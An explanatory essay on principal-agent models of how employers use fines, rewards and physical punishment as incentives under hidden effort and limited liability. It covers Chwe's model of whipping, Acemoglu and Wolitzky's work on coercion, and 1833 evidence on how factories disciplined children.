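# Principal-agent models of pain and punishment as incentives

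## Hidden effort and the two conditions every incentive scheme must meet

A principal-agent model is a mathematical model of a relationship in which one party, the principal, wants work done and another, the agent, does it. Economists use these models to study insurers and drivers, landlords and tenants, and shareholders and managers. In the models of pain and punishment, the principal is an employer and the agent is a worker. Most of the wider literature is about pay and little of it is about force, which is odd given the historical record. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that for most of human history, most labour transactions were coercive, in the form of slavery, serfdom or other forced labour.

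These models are meant to explain why a self-interested employer would hurt workers instead of paying them. Some employers are cruel, but the models assume an employer who cares only about profit. *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) starts from the idea that "One reason a person hurts another is to get that person to do something." Pay can do the same, so the models are meant to identify when pain costs the employer less. Showing that hurting workers is profitable does not justify it. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan have argued over the related question of how employers would treat workers who are copies of human minds running on computers.

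### Why the employer cannot simply pay for effort

An employer usually sees the result of a worker's effort but not the effort itself. A landlord can weigh the harvest but does not know how carefully the tenant picked the crop. If effort were visible, the employer could pay for it when it happened and pay nothing when it didn't. The worker bears the burden of the effort while the employer collects the proceeds, so a worker on a flat wage would rather not make the effort at all. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) credits the standard model of it to Holmström (1979) and to Grossman and Hart (1983).

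Luck makes the problem hard. Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if effort determined the result with certainty, the employer could infer the effort from the result and write the contract accordingly. Because luck also affects the result, a careful worker sometimes fails and an idle one sometimes succeeds. The employer can only promise one treatment after success and another after failure.

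In the model, the employer first offers a contract that lists what will happen after each result, and the worker accepts or refuses. A worker who accepts then decides whether to make the effort. Once the result comes in, the employer carries out the contract. Laffont and Martimort point out that this set-up assumes the employer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a court enforces the signed contract.

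### The two conditions

The worker gets s after success and f after failure, both before subtracting the cost of effort, c. Effort raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The first condition on any scheme meant to produce effort is the incentive constraint, which requires that working leave the worker at least as well off as shirking.

p₁s + (1 − p₁)f − c ≥ p₀s + (1 − p₀)f

The left side is the worker's average payoff from working and the right side is the average payoff from shirking. Collecting terms gives a much simpler form:

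s − f ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀)

The payoffs for success and failure enter the formula only through the gap between them. A scheme can create that gap by making success pleasant or failure unpleasant, and the worker's decision about effort will be the same. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, makes it the main lesson about incentive contracts that their purpose is to create a difference in payoffs, which either reward or punishment can do. The formula also shows that a job is hard to motivate when effort barely changes the odds of success, because p₁ − p₀ is then small and the gap has to be very large.

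The other condition is the participation constraint, which says that accepting the job must leave the worker at least as well off as refusing it:

p₁s + (1 − p₁)f − c ≥ u

Here u is the outside option, the utility the worker gets by refusing or leaving. The incentive and participation constraints are also commonly called incentive compatibility and individual rationality, as in Carroll's *Contract Theory* (2021). Anything the worker gets from the job beyond u is a rent, which a profit-seeking employer would like to keep at zero. The incentive constraint determines how far apart s and f must be, and the participation constraint how high they must be overall.

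### A worked example with fines

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the worker makes an effort and 0.5 if not. Effort costs the worker 4. Success is worth 30 to the employer, and failure is worth 0. The worker's outside option is also worth 0. Both sides are risk-neutral, which means they care only about average payoffs.

Effort is worthwhile here because it raises the average value of the work by 12, from 15 to 27, and costs 4. The worker will make the effort only if the payoff after success exceeds the payoff after failure by at least 4/0.4 = 10.

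Now suppose the worker has savings and the employer can levy fines. With a gap of exactly 10, a worker who makes the effort gets f for certain, plus 10 nine times in ten, minus 4 for the effort, which comes to f + 5 on average. The participation constraint requires this to be at least 0, so the lowest f the employer can set is −5, which makes s +5. The worker receives 5 after success and pays 5 after failure. Laffont and Martimort's general solution, f = −p₀c/(p₁ − p₀) and s = (1 − p₀)c/(p₁ − p₀), gives the same two numbers.

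On average the employer pays 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. That just covers the cost of the effort, so the worker has no rent. The employer keeps 27 − 4 = 23, compared with 15 from paying nothing and getting no effort. An employer who could observe the worker's effort would also pay 4 and keep 23. Hidden effort therefore costs this employer nothing, which is why Laffont and Martimort conclude that moral hazard is not an issue when the worker is risk-neutral and can pay the penalty.

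Harsher fines would also work. Carroll describes what economists call selling the firm to the agent, in which the worker pays a lump sum up front and keeps everything the work brings in. In the running example the price would be 23, so the worker would gain 7 after success and lose 23 after failure, which again averages 4. Rasmusen uses the same odds in a similar case, but with effort costing 10 and an outside option of 5, and gets a fine of 345 after failure and a payment of 55 after success. Rasmusen then rules out this contract because the executive owns nothing. The fine of 5 in the running example is the mildest one that leaves the worker no rent.

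Fines can also be part of the best contract when there are more than two possible results. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) models an employer who watches a system change over time and applies a statistical test for effort. Unless a rule forbids negative payments, the best contract in this model generally fines an agent whose record resembles that of someone who made little effort.

The scheme in the example works, so every worker makes the effort, and every fine falls on someone who did the work but looked like a shirker through bad luck. The employer knows this but has to collect the fines anyway, because a fine that nobody expects to pay gives workers no incentive to work. After subtracting the cost of effort, nine workers in ten finish 1 ahead and the tenth finishes 9 behind.

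Risk-neutral workers accept that gamble without extra pay, but real workers generally want compensation for it. Laffont and Martimort illustrate this with a simple utility function for a worker who dislikes risk. Putting the example's numbers into that function, with the risk-aversion parameter at 0.1, gives a payment of 6.25 after success and a fine of 3.75 after failure. The employer pays 5.25 on average, which is 0.45 more than would be needed if the effort were visible, because the worker has to be compensated for the risk.

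The worker's outside option also affects whether the scheme includes a fine. If the value of that option rises from 0 to 5, both payments rise by 5, so the risk-neutral worker gets 10 after success and 0 after failure. The gap between the payments is unchanged, but the worker no longer pays a fine for failure. When a worker has decent alternatives, the employer has to offer enough that missing out on the money is a sufficient threat.

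### Why an employer who can levy fines has no use for pain

In these models, pain means any non-monetary penalty that lowers the worker's utility without giving the employer anything of value. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the worker's payoff is the wage minus the punishment and the disutility of effort. The employer's payoff is the value of the output minus the wage and any spending on coercion, and does not include the punishment.

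Suppose the risk-neutral worker in the earlier example, whose outside option is 0, faces a beating instead of the fine and dislikes it exactly as much as losing 5. The worker's payoffs are still +5 after success and −5 after failure, so both constraints hold and the worker still accepts the job and makes the effort. The employer is worse off, because they pay 5 nine times in ten and collect nothing the tenth time, an average cost of 4.5, compared with 4 under the fine. The extra 0.5 is the fine of 5 that the employer would have collected one time in ten.

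The same swap works on any scheme that contains pain. The employer can replace the pain with a fine that the worker would dislike just as much. The worker's choices stay the same, and the employer gains the amount of the fine. This holds even if the worker is risk-averse. A risk-averse worker minds losing 3.75 as much as a risk-neutral one minds losing 5, so the fine is smaller, but the employer still collects it, whereas a beating brings in nothing. Even this comparison favors pain, because it assumes that a beating costs nothing to administer.

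The economist Gary Becker drew the same contrast for criminal penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), using a multiplier that converts the offender's loss into society's loss. For fines the multiplier is about zero because, apart from collection costs, someone else gains what the offender loses. For prison it is well above one, because guards and buildings cost money on top of what the prisoner suffers. Becker puts torture close to one, because inflicting it costs others little and nobody gains anything that would offset the victim's loss.

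So a profit-seeking employer who can fine workers will not whip them. This holds only if the worker has money to take and the law lets the employer take it. When either condition fails, economists say the worker has limited liability, and every case for pain in the models starts from this assumption.

### Three meanings of "punishment"

Writers on incentives use "punishment" for at least three things. An employer may withhold a reward, such as a bonus, from a worker who fails. The worker has wasted the effort but lost nothing else, and the employer keeps the bonus. An employer may instead take money from the worker, and so gains what the worker loses. Or the employer may inflict a non-monetary harm, which doesn't benefit the employer.

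Xu Lee (2019), in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, takes as a baseline the treatment that costs the principal least, with no reward and no punishment, and counts only worse treatment than that as punishment. Non-monetary punishments are costly to the principal. For example, a parent who assigns chores as a penalty has to supervise the child, and a community that locks people up has to pay for the jail. Expectations can shift the baseline. Xu Lee remarks that in an office where people expect good conditions, failing to provide free smoothies counts as a punishment. This blurs the distinction between withholding and harming, but not the one that matters most for the employer's accounts, between penalties that bring in money and penalties that don't.

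Treating all punishment as a loss of money can obscure the role of pain as an incentive. Laffont and Martimort write that an agent with no wealth cannot be punished, which is correct within their model because money is the only instrument. Outside the model, a worker with no money can still be whipped. Rasmusen notes that economists leave penalties "like boiling-in-oil" out of the options open to a legal business. Chwe's model includes such penalties.

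### Utility and felt suffering

All the quantities above are in units of utility, which economists use to represent preferences, so a payoff of −5 does not measure suffering. As the philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the utility of an option marks its place in a person's preference ranking. It is not a kind of pleasure or a further good that people pursue alongside health or money. The numbers in the running example carry a little more information than a ranking, because the worker uses them to weigh gambles and because a risk-neutral worker's utility can be counted in money. A beating "worth 5" is one that the worker would give up 5 to avoid, however much it hurts.

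In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish decision utility from experienced utility using an imaginary patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives a painful shock. The patient never remembers the shock, so each morning he or she is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility, even though the one that shocks has lower experienced utility.

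People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the same split. In a study reported by Kahneman and colleagues, colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their overall judgments correlated with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments (0.67), but hardly at all with how long the procedure took (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before, and the patients in this half remembered the procedure as less bad.

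If workers remember beatings as patients remember colonoscopies, which the study did not test, a longer beating could add much suffering but very little incentive. Treating utility as a measure of suffering therefore requires assuming that what a worker would give up to avoid a penalty rises in proportion to how bad the penalty feels. For people who know what a whip is like, that assumption is probably right about which penalties feel worse but unreliable about how much worse. The incentive constraint does not need the assumption, because it would hold with the same numbers for an agent that avoided penalties but felt nothing.

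## Why fines fail when the worker owns nothing

The fine of 5 in the running example works only if the worker has 5 to lose. Limited liability caps what the employer can take at what the worker owns, so the wage of a worker who owns nothing cannot fall below zero, whatever the result.

Sappington (1983), in *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, worked out how such a cap changes the contract. Earlier models assumed that some institution would hold the worker to the agreement, even if it proved ruinous. Sappington mentions that the worker could hand over a lump sum on signing, but this fails when the worker has less than the required sum and cannot insure against a bad outcome. In the running example, a worker who wanted to buy the whole job would need 23 in cash. Limited liability also covers people who have money. Bankruptcy clauses and the company charters that protect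 shareholders both cap losses, and a society may want to guarantee everyone a subsistence income.

### The running example without fines

The job and the worker's outside option are the same as before, so the payoff after success must still exceed the payoff after failure by at least 10. Since the worker cannot receive less than 0 after failure, the cheapest scheme pays 0 after failure and 10 after success.

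A worker who makes the effort succeeds nine times in ten and so earns 9 on average. Subtracting 4 for the effort leaves 5, which is all rent because the outside option is 0. The employer keeps 27 − 9 = 18. That is less than the 23 available with fines but more than the 15 from paying nothing, so the employer still pays for effort.

The rent exists because idle workers sometimes get lucky. An idle worker succeeds half the time and collects 10 for each success, so idling pays 5 on average. The employer cannot push an idle worker's average pay below that, and workers will make the effort only if it leaves them at least as well off as idling.

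The general case follows the same steps. Suppose the employer can take at most ℓ from the worker. The employer sets the payment after failure as low as possible and adds the required gap to get the payment after success:

f = −ℓ

s = −ℓ + c / (p₁ − p₀)

Putting these into the worker's average payoff from working, and subtracting the outside option, gives the rent:

rent = p₀c / (p₁ − p₀) − ℓ − u

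If the right side is zero or negative, the worker has enough money or good enough alternatives for the employer to eliminate the rent. In the running example, the first term is 0.5 × 4/0.4 = 5.

| Worker's savings | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Average pay | Rent | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 23 |

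Each unit of the worker's savings, up to 5, is worth a full unit to the employer. The employer collects the fine only one time in ten, but making it one unit larger also lets the employer cut the payment after success by one unit, and the employer makes that payment nine times in ten.

A better outside option also removes the rent, but without lowering the worker's pay. If that option is worth 5, the 5 the worker keeps after the cost of effort only matches what they could have had elsewhere.

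### When the employer gives up on effort

Now suppose success is worth 20 instead of 30. Effort is still worthwhile, because it raises the average value of the work from 10 to 18 and costs only 4. But an employer who pays for effort keeps 18 − 9 = 9, while one who pays nothing keeps 10. The employer therefore lets the worker idle. The job's total value to both sides is then 10 instead of 14, and the worker loses the rent.

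Let V be the value of success. Effort is worth its cost when (p₁ − p₀)V exceeds c, but the employer will pay for it only when (p₁ − p₀)V exceeds p₁c/(p₁ − p₀), the cost of effort plus the rent. In the running example, effort is worth its cost when success is worth more than 10, but the employer will pay for it only when success is worth more than 22.5.

When output can take more levels, the employer may ask for less effort rather than none. In Sappington's model, the worker signs the contract, learns whether conditions are good or bad, and then chooses how much to produce. The employer sees only the output. In one of the paper's examples, producing an amount x costs the worker x² in bad conditions and x²/4 in good ones, so the efficient amounts are 1/2 and 2. But a worker in good conditions can pretend they are bad, produce 1/2, and receive 1/4 for work that cost only 1/16. To prevent this,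 the employer has to pay 3/16 above cost in good conditions.

If the two conditions are equally likely, the employer does better by asking for only 2/7 in bad conditions. The worker then gains less by pretending that conditions are bad, so the extra payment falls to 3/49. The total value of the work falls from 0.625 to about 0.60, but the employer's average profit rises from about 0.53 to 0.57 because the extra payment is smaller. If the cap on the worker's losses is loose enough, the employer has no reason to do this, because it can let the worker keep the surplus in good conditions and charge for it in advance.

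*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) studies a worker who chooses effort before luck affects output. Limited liability protects both sides, and the employer's share may not fall as output rises. If both parties are risk-neutral, the best contract is a debt, under which the employer takes everything up to a fixed amount and the worker keeps the rest. Poor results leave the worker with nothing, as failure does in the running example, so the incentive to work comes entirely from good results. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) extends this analysis and finds that the best contract can instead be a capped bonus, depending on which results give the employer the greatest return from rewarding effort.

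When effort can vary continuously, economists usually solve these models by checking only whether the worker would benefit from slightly more or less effort. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) prove that this shortcut is broadly valid under limited liability if the worker's outside option is good enough. In their basic examples, almost any positive reservation wage is enough. Their guarantee is weakest for workers with no decent alternative, and models of pain are mostly about these workers.

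### How much value limited liability can destroy

In *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016) worked out how large the waste can get. They divided the job's total value under the best effort level by its total value under the level the employer chooses to pay for. In the running example with success worth 20, that ratio is 14/10 = 1.4. They found that the worst possible ratio equals the number of effort levels open to the worker. With two levels, limited liability can waste at most half the job's value, and with ten levels it can waste up to nine-tenths.

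The result applies to a risk-neutral employer and worker, with a finite number of effort levels and results, no negative wages and an outside option of zero. It also needs three assumptions about effort:

- Better results are stronger evidence of greater effort.
- Each further increase in the chance of the best result costs the worker at least as much per unit as the one before.
- As effort rises, the total value of the job climbs to a single peak and does not climb again after falling.

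An earlier paper by the same team, *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (2010), gives a short proof for two effort levels. In the notation used here, an employer who pays for effort keeps the total value of the job minus the rent, p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). Since effort is worthwhile, c is at most (p₁ − p₀)V, so the rent is at most p₀V, the value of what an idle worker produces. If the employer chooses idleness, p₀V must therefore be at least the job's total value with effort minus p₀V, so the value with effort is at most twice the value without it.

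For a job with two effort levels and two results, where an idle worker costs nothing and failure is worth nothing, the worst ratio is 2 − p₀/p₁. In the running example that is about 1.44, reached when success is worth 22.5. The loss gets close to half only when an idle worker's chance of success is tiny compared with a diligent worker's. Balmaceda and colleagues also give a bound of 1 + ln(r), which does not grow with the number of effort levels. In this formula, r is the chance of the best result under the highest effort divided by its chance under the lowest. In the example r is 1.8, so the bound is about 1.59.

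These worst cases do not measure how much is lost to limited liability in ordinary jobs. The contracts behind them are also odd, because the employer pays a bonus only for the best result. If results could vary continuously, this would require an infinite bonus for an event with probability zero, which the team concedes is unrealistic. The 2010 paper also shows that the loss has no limit if the law sets a minimum wage above the lowest value the worker might produce, since the employer may then not hire anyone.

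### Why poverty makes pain attractive

A scheme that replaces the fine of 5 with an equally unwelcome beating costs the employer 4.5 on average, whether or not the worker has savings. Fines are cheaper, but the employer can collect them only if the worker has savings. If the worker has none, the employer's alternative is to offer rewards at a cost of 9, so the beating saves 4.5 minus whatever it costs to administer.

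An employer cannot fine a worker who owns nothing, and so must rely on rewards, which are expensive. Inflicting pain is cheap only compared with paying these rewards. Chwe's model of whipping starts from this comparison.

The 2010 paper proves that the employer's profit without limited liability is at most the profit with limited liability multiplied by the number of effort levels. An employer who uses pain cannot do better than one who can levy fines, so with two effort levels, pain can at most double the profit from a worker who is free to refuse the job.

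### Very severe and very rare punishment

An employer has to pay a reward every time the worker succeeds, but penalizes the worker only when something goes wrong. If diligent workers were almost never penalized, they would need almost no extra pay for the risk, and the employer could pay them little more than it takes to compensate them for their effort.

In some jobs, diligent workers can avoid the penalty altogether. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) gives the example of output that equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the employer wants an effort of 2, any output below 2 proves that the worker slacked. The employer can therefore pay a flat wage for output of 2 or more and threaten a severe penalty for anything less.

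An inspector who sometimes misses shirkers but never accuses a diligent worker would work equally well. Holmström (1979) notes that a monitor with some chance of detecting any shirking can bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the ideal. In the running example, an inspector who catches one shirker in a thousand is enough if the penalty is equivalent to a loss of 4,000 for the worker, since the average loss from shirking is then 4.

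Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which dates from 1975, gives conditions under which contracts based only on observable results can come arbitrarily close to the ideal, even when no result proves guilt. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, states the theorem for normally distributed output, where effort shifts the whole bell curve upward. The employer pays a flat wage if output stays above a very low threshold and imposes a severe punishment if it doesn't. If the punishment has no limit, the employer can keep lowering the threshold and raising the severity, and the cost of the scheme approaches what it would be if effort were visible.

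This works because very bad results are very strong evidence of shirking. Suppose that effort still costs the worker 4 but now raises average output by one standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread. A shirker's output is about 7 times as likely as a diligent worker's to fall at least two standard deviations below the diligent average, and about 110 times as likely to fall at least five below it. The table gives the punishment needed to deter shirking at each threshold, and the flat wage that compensates a diligent worker for the effort and the risk.

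| Threshold (standard deviations below the diligent average) | Diligent workers punished | Severity of punishment | Flat wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 29 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 187 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 3,000 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 127,000 | 4.04 |

The wage falls toward 4, but the severity of the punishment grows much faster. Going from the third row to the fourth saves the employer about 0.06 per worker and makes the punishment about 42 times as severe.

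The theorem needs unlimited punishment and a signal that can provide arbitrarily strong evidence of shirking. The original version of the running example lacks such a signal, because a shirker fails half the time and a diligent worker one time in ten, which makes failure only five times as likely after shirking. With that evidence, no beating is harsh enough to bring the employer's average wage bill below 4.5, because workers would need higher pay to accept a harsher one.

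### Why employers stop short of extreme penalties

Real punishments have limits. If the worst thing an employer can do to a worker is equivalent to a loss of 200, the scheme in the table cannot go much beyond its second row. The scheme also works only if the employer carries out the threat. Stole points out that, once the worker has made the effort but before the result is known, both sides could gain by replacing the contract with a less risky one. If an employer is known to do this, the threat no longer gives workers a reason to make the effort.

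Even within these limits, American firms in the 1980s used much milder penalties than the theory recommends. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) modelled a firm that can spend money on watching its workers and can also demand a deposit, which workers forfeit if they are caught shirking. As long as the firm has some chance of catching shirkers without paying to watch them, its cheapest policy is to spend nothing on watching and demand a very large deposit. If shirking is worth 1 to the worker and the firm catches one shirker in a hundred, a deposit of 100 is enough.

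Firms mostly relied on extensive monitoring rather than on spot checks with severe penalties. About 7% of workers in the US private sector outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and businesses spent roughly $12 billion a year on security. Firms could have saved up to $3 billion a year by recovering the frequent-flyer rewards that employees earned on business trips, but Dickens and colleagues found no firm that had tried to recover them with spot checks and severe penalties.

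Limited liability, in the narrow sense that workers lack the money to pay, explains only part of why employers do not levy large fines. People often use the same argument to explain why societies imprison criminals instead of fining them. Dickens and colleagues doubt that lack of money is a sufficient explanation, because most workers have some savings. If poverty were the only obstacle, firms would take those savings, or at least start workers on a wage of zero, but they rarely did either.

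Another possibility is that firms sometimes punish innocent workers, so risk-averse workers would demand high pay to accept the risk of a huge penalty. Dickens and colleagues are sceptical of this too. They cite theoretical work showing that large penalties with very little monitoring remain the cheapest policy even when tests are imperfect, provided the tests are accurate enough. Workers should also welcome close monitoring if it mainly protected the innocent, but many were campaigning for laws against computer monitoring.

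The employer may also cheat. A firm that keeps the fine has a reason to find workers guilty. Giving the money to charity does not solve the problem, because the firm can still threaten to declare a worker guilty unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. An employer who can whip workers gains nothing from the pain itself, but can likewise use the threat of it to demand more than the contract requires. Dickens and colleagues accept that the risk of cheating puts some limit on penalties, but doubt that it is what restrains the typical firm. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect could demand bigger deposits and pay lower wages, but they paid higher wages.

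The law is a more likely explanation. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes one side pay much more than the harm it caused, but a penalty has to be that large to make up for rare detection. However, courts decided few labour cases on this rule, which is surprising if it often prevented employers from using such penalties.

Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most. Supervisors are reluctant to impose punishments that seem out of proportion to the offence, and harsh rules aimed at a few shirkers can offend the many workers who would have done their jobs anyway. Their evidence is indirect and comes mainly from personnel textbooks, surveys about fairness and studies of how workers respond to treatment they resent.

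Most of these restraints depend on who the worker is. Courts that would strike down a ruinous fine on a shop assistant often enforced a slave owner's right to whip, and a slave owner did not have to worry about deterring job applicants. The limits on how much a person can suffer, and on how well output reveals effort, apply in both cases.

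## Chwe's model of pain as an incentive

Chwe modeled when it is rational for employers to threaten workers with pain, and which workers they hurt. In the model, pain falls on workers who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives, so a penniless worker with several job offers does not count as poor. When a worker has no savings and an outside option of 0, rewards alone cost the employer 9 on average, while a mix of pay and beatings costs 4.5.

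### The premises

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call Chwe's paper the work closest to their own. As they describe it, the employer cannot see effort, just as in the models of fines and rewards, and so sometimes beats diligent workers who had bad luck.

The worker also has no wealth, so the employer cannot fine them. But the employer can hurt the worker as well as pay them. Suppose for now that inflicting pain costs the employer nothing, though in practice someone has to inflict it.

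Finally, the employer cannot change the worker's outside option, and the participation constraint now includes the risk of a beating. The outside option can be negative, because zero is the utility of someone who does no work and receives neither pay nor pain, and a person facing hunger may be much worse off than that.

### How the outside option decides between pay and pain

In the running example, the gap between the payoffs is still 10, whatever the worker's alternatives, and a worker who makes the effort still averages f + 5. Setting this equal to the outside option u gives both payoffs:

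s = u + 5

f = u − 5

A positive payoff represents a wage and a negative one represents a beating. If u is 5 or more, neither payoff is negative and the employer uses no pain. If u is between −5 and 5, the employer pays the worker for success and beats them for failure. When u falls to −5, the wage for success reaches zero and the employer uses only pain.

When a worker's outside option is below −5, a profit-seeking employer has no reason to beat the worker after success, even though the formula prescribes it. Wages are already zero, and a beating worth 10 after failure is enough to produce the effort. A worker whose outside option is −8 therefore ends up at −5 and earns a rent of 3.

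| Outside option | After success | After failure | Average pay | Average pain | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | paid 15 | paid 5 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | paid 10 | paid 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | paid 7 | beating worth 3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 20.7 |
| 0 | paid 5 | beating worth 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| −3 | paid 2 | beating worth 8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| −5 | paid 0 | beating worth 10 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
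| −8 | paid 0 | beating worth 10 | 0 | 1 | 27 |

These workers all do the same job equally well and fail at the same rate. The employer beats some and not others only because they differ in what they could get elsewhere.

The general thresholds come from the same steps. The employer uses pain when u is below p₀c/(p₁ − p₀), and pays something when u is above −(1 − p₀)c/(p₁ − p₀). In the standard limited-liability model, the upper threshold is the outside option at which a worker without savings stops earning a rent. The employer therefore hurts exactly those workers who would otherwise have earned a rent, and does so to recover the rent.

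When u is between −5 and 5, an employer who can only offer rewards leaves the worker a rent of 5 − u. If the employer can also inflict pain, the worker keeps none of this rent. The employer gains nine-tenths of what the worker loses, and the other tenth is lost to the pain inflicted on workers who were diligent but failed. At u = 0, the worker loses 5, the employer gains 4.5, and 0.5 is lost to pain.

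Savings protect a worker from pain just as a good outside option does, because the employer takes money first and uses pain only for what the money does not cover. In the example, the employer uses no pain once the worker's savings and outside option add up to 5.

The amount of pain also depends on the job. Suppose effort raises the chance of success only to 0.7 instead of 0.9. The gap between the payoffs must then be 20, and the employer uses pain on anyone whose outside option is below 10. A worker with an outside option of 0 receives 10 for success and a beating that inflicts 10 units of pain for failure. Three in ten diligent workers fail, so average pain is 3, six times what it was. The employer will use this scheme only if success is worth more than 35. For valuable work that depends heavily on luck, the model therefore predicts more severe beatings and more beatings of people who did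 nothing wrong.

### When pain adds to the total value of the job

Suppose success is worth 20 and the worker's outside option is 0. An employer who can only offer rewards lets the worker idle and keeps 10, and the worker gets 0. If the employer can also use pain, inducing effort costs 4.5 in average pay, which leaves the employer 13.5 of an average output of 18. The worker still gets 0 on average, since the pay exactly covers the effort and the risk of a beating. The total value of the job therefore rises from 10 to 13.5, and forbidding pain would cost the employer 3.5 without benefiting the worker. Fines would raise the total slightly more, to 14, but this worker has no money to pay them.

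Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that coercion in Chwe's model typically increases efficiency. In the running example, it does so only when success is worth between 11.25 and 22.5. Below that range, the employer does not induce effort even when pain is available. Above it, the employer would induce effort without pain, so pain only transfers rent from the worker to the employer, and a tenth of the rent is lost in the transfer. When success is worth 30, forbidding pain would raise the worker's payoff from 0 to 5, lower the employer's by 4.5, and raise the total by 0.5.

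Pain can also increase effort but reduce the job's total value. Suppose the worker can choose any chance of success a between 0 and 1, at a cost of a²/2, and success is worth 0.5. The outside option is 0. An employer who can only pay will offer 0.25 for success, the worker will choose a one in four chance of success, and the total value will be about 0.094. An employer who can also use pain will get the worker to choose a one in three chance. But two workers in three will fail and suffer, and the total value will fall to about 0.074. So whether pain is efficient depends on the job, even if every worker is free to turn the job down.

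### What changes if the worker cannot refuse

The worker in the example with success worth 20 is no worse off only because the participation constraint requires it. Without that constraint, the employer will pay nothing and threaten a beating that lowers the worker's payoff by 10 if the work fails. The worker makes the effort and ends up at −5 on average, while the employer keeps 18. Total value is therefore a poor guide to whether the arrangement is acceptable, since it rises from 10 with an idle worker to 13 because the employer gains 8 and the worker loses 5.

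This seriously limits how far the efficiency result applies to slavery, where the worker could not refuse. Chwe acknowledges this in a definition that Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote: forcing someone to be your labourer means getting them to work by changing their reservation utility, directly or indirectly. Chwe then assumes that the employer cannot change it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop that assumption, let the employer spend money on making refusal worse, and reach the opposite conclusion about efficiency.

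The definition also helps explain Chwe's claim to correct a confusion in earlier models of slavery. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Findlay (1975) and Canarella and Tomaske (1975) treated slaves as machines whose output depends on how much payment and force the owner uses, and Barzel (1977) assumed, rather than derived, that slaves work harder than free workers. Chwe's working-paper version, *Violence in Incentives*, cites all three papers.

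In Chwe's model, the worker chooses how hard to work, whereas in a machine model the economist assumes that more force produces more output. The effect of pain on effort therefore depends on when the employer inflicts it. An employer who beats workers equally after success and failure gets no extra effort, because the beatings don't change the difference between the two payoffs. They only make the job less attractive, so a worker who is free to leave will want higher pay to stay.

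The confusion was probably between hurting people to make them work harder and hurting them to make them take the job. A machine chooses neither how hard to work nor whether to take a job, so a model of machines cannot separate the two. Chwe's model separates them, and it implies that whipping is not proof of slavery, because a free person with bad enough alternatives may accept a job that includes beatings.

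### Why factory owners beat children and not adults

Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers but not adult ones. Suppose an adult whose alternatives are worth 6 and a child whose alternatives are worth 0 do the same task. The employer can motivate the adult by paying 11 for success and 1 for failure, and the child by paying 5 for success and beating them for failure.

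Some employers would have liked to beat adults as well. Pollard, in *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* (1963), quotes the pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood, whose men went off to a local festival in 1772 despite threats: "I would have thrash'd them right heartily if I could." Skilled workers were hard to replace, so employers in trades that depended on them were reluctant even to dismiss anyone.

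How often employers beat children is harder to establish. Kirby (2014), in *The Ill-Treatment of Working Children*, writes that most historians have implied that abuse was common, but relied on selective evidence from early government inquiries and rarely questioned it. One of the main sources is the parliamentary committee that Michael Sadler chaired in 1831–32. According to *Book Review* (1991), published by the free-market foundation FEE, the committee heard only hostile witnesses, whom a leading campaigner against the factories had coached.

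In 1833, a commission asked factories how they made children obey. Pollard counted the answers from 595 firms in four districts, and some firms named more than one method.

| Method | Answers |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 353 |
| Threat of dismissal | 48 |
| Fines and deductions | 101 |
| Corporal punishment | 55 |
| Complaint to parents | 13 |
| Degrading dress, or confinement to the mill | 5 |
| Reward or premium | 23 |
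| Promotion or higher wages | 9 |
| Kindness | 2 |

Pollard considers the figure for corporal punishment obviously too low, since most of the firms were anxious to deny that they beat children. Firms also had good reason to boast of prizes and promotions, yet they named punishments about seventeen times as often. This fits the basic idea that rewards are an expensive way to motivate people who have nothing.

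Dismissal is harder for Chwe's account to explain. The threat works only on workers who are better off in the job than out of it. In the running example, a worker with an outside option of 0 who is both paid and beaten has no rent, and therefore loses nothing if dismissed. If the answers are even roughly honest, many mills left children or their families some rent and threatened to take it away, though nothing in Chwe's premises stopped the mills from using beatings to recover it. Bad alternatives make beatings and dismissal both effective threats, so they cannot by themselves explain why a mill chose one over the other.

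Pollard's evidence on apprentices suggests that employers turned to pain when they lacked other penalties, as the limited liability premise implies, but that they often lacked the power to dismiss, not only the power to fine. Masters commonly beat apprentices because few other sanctions were possible, and many employers abolished apprenticeship so that they could dismiss workers.

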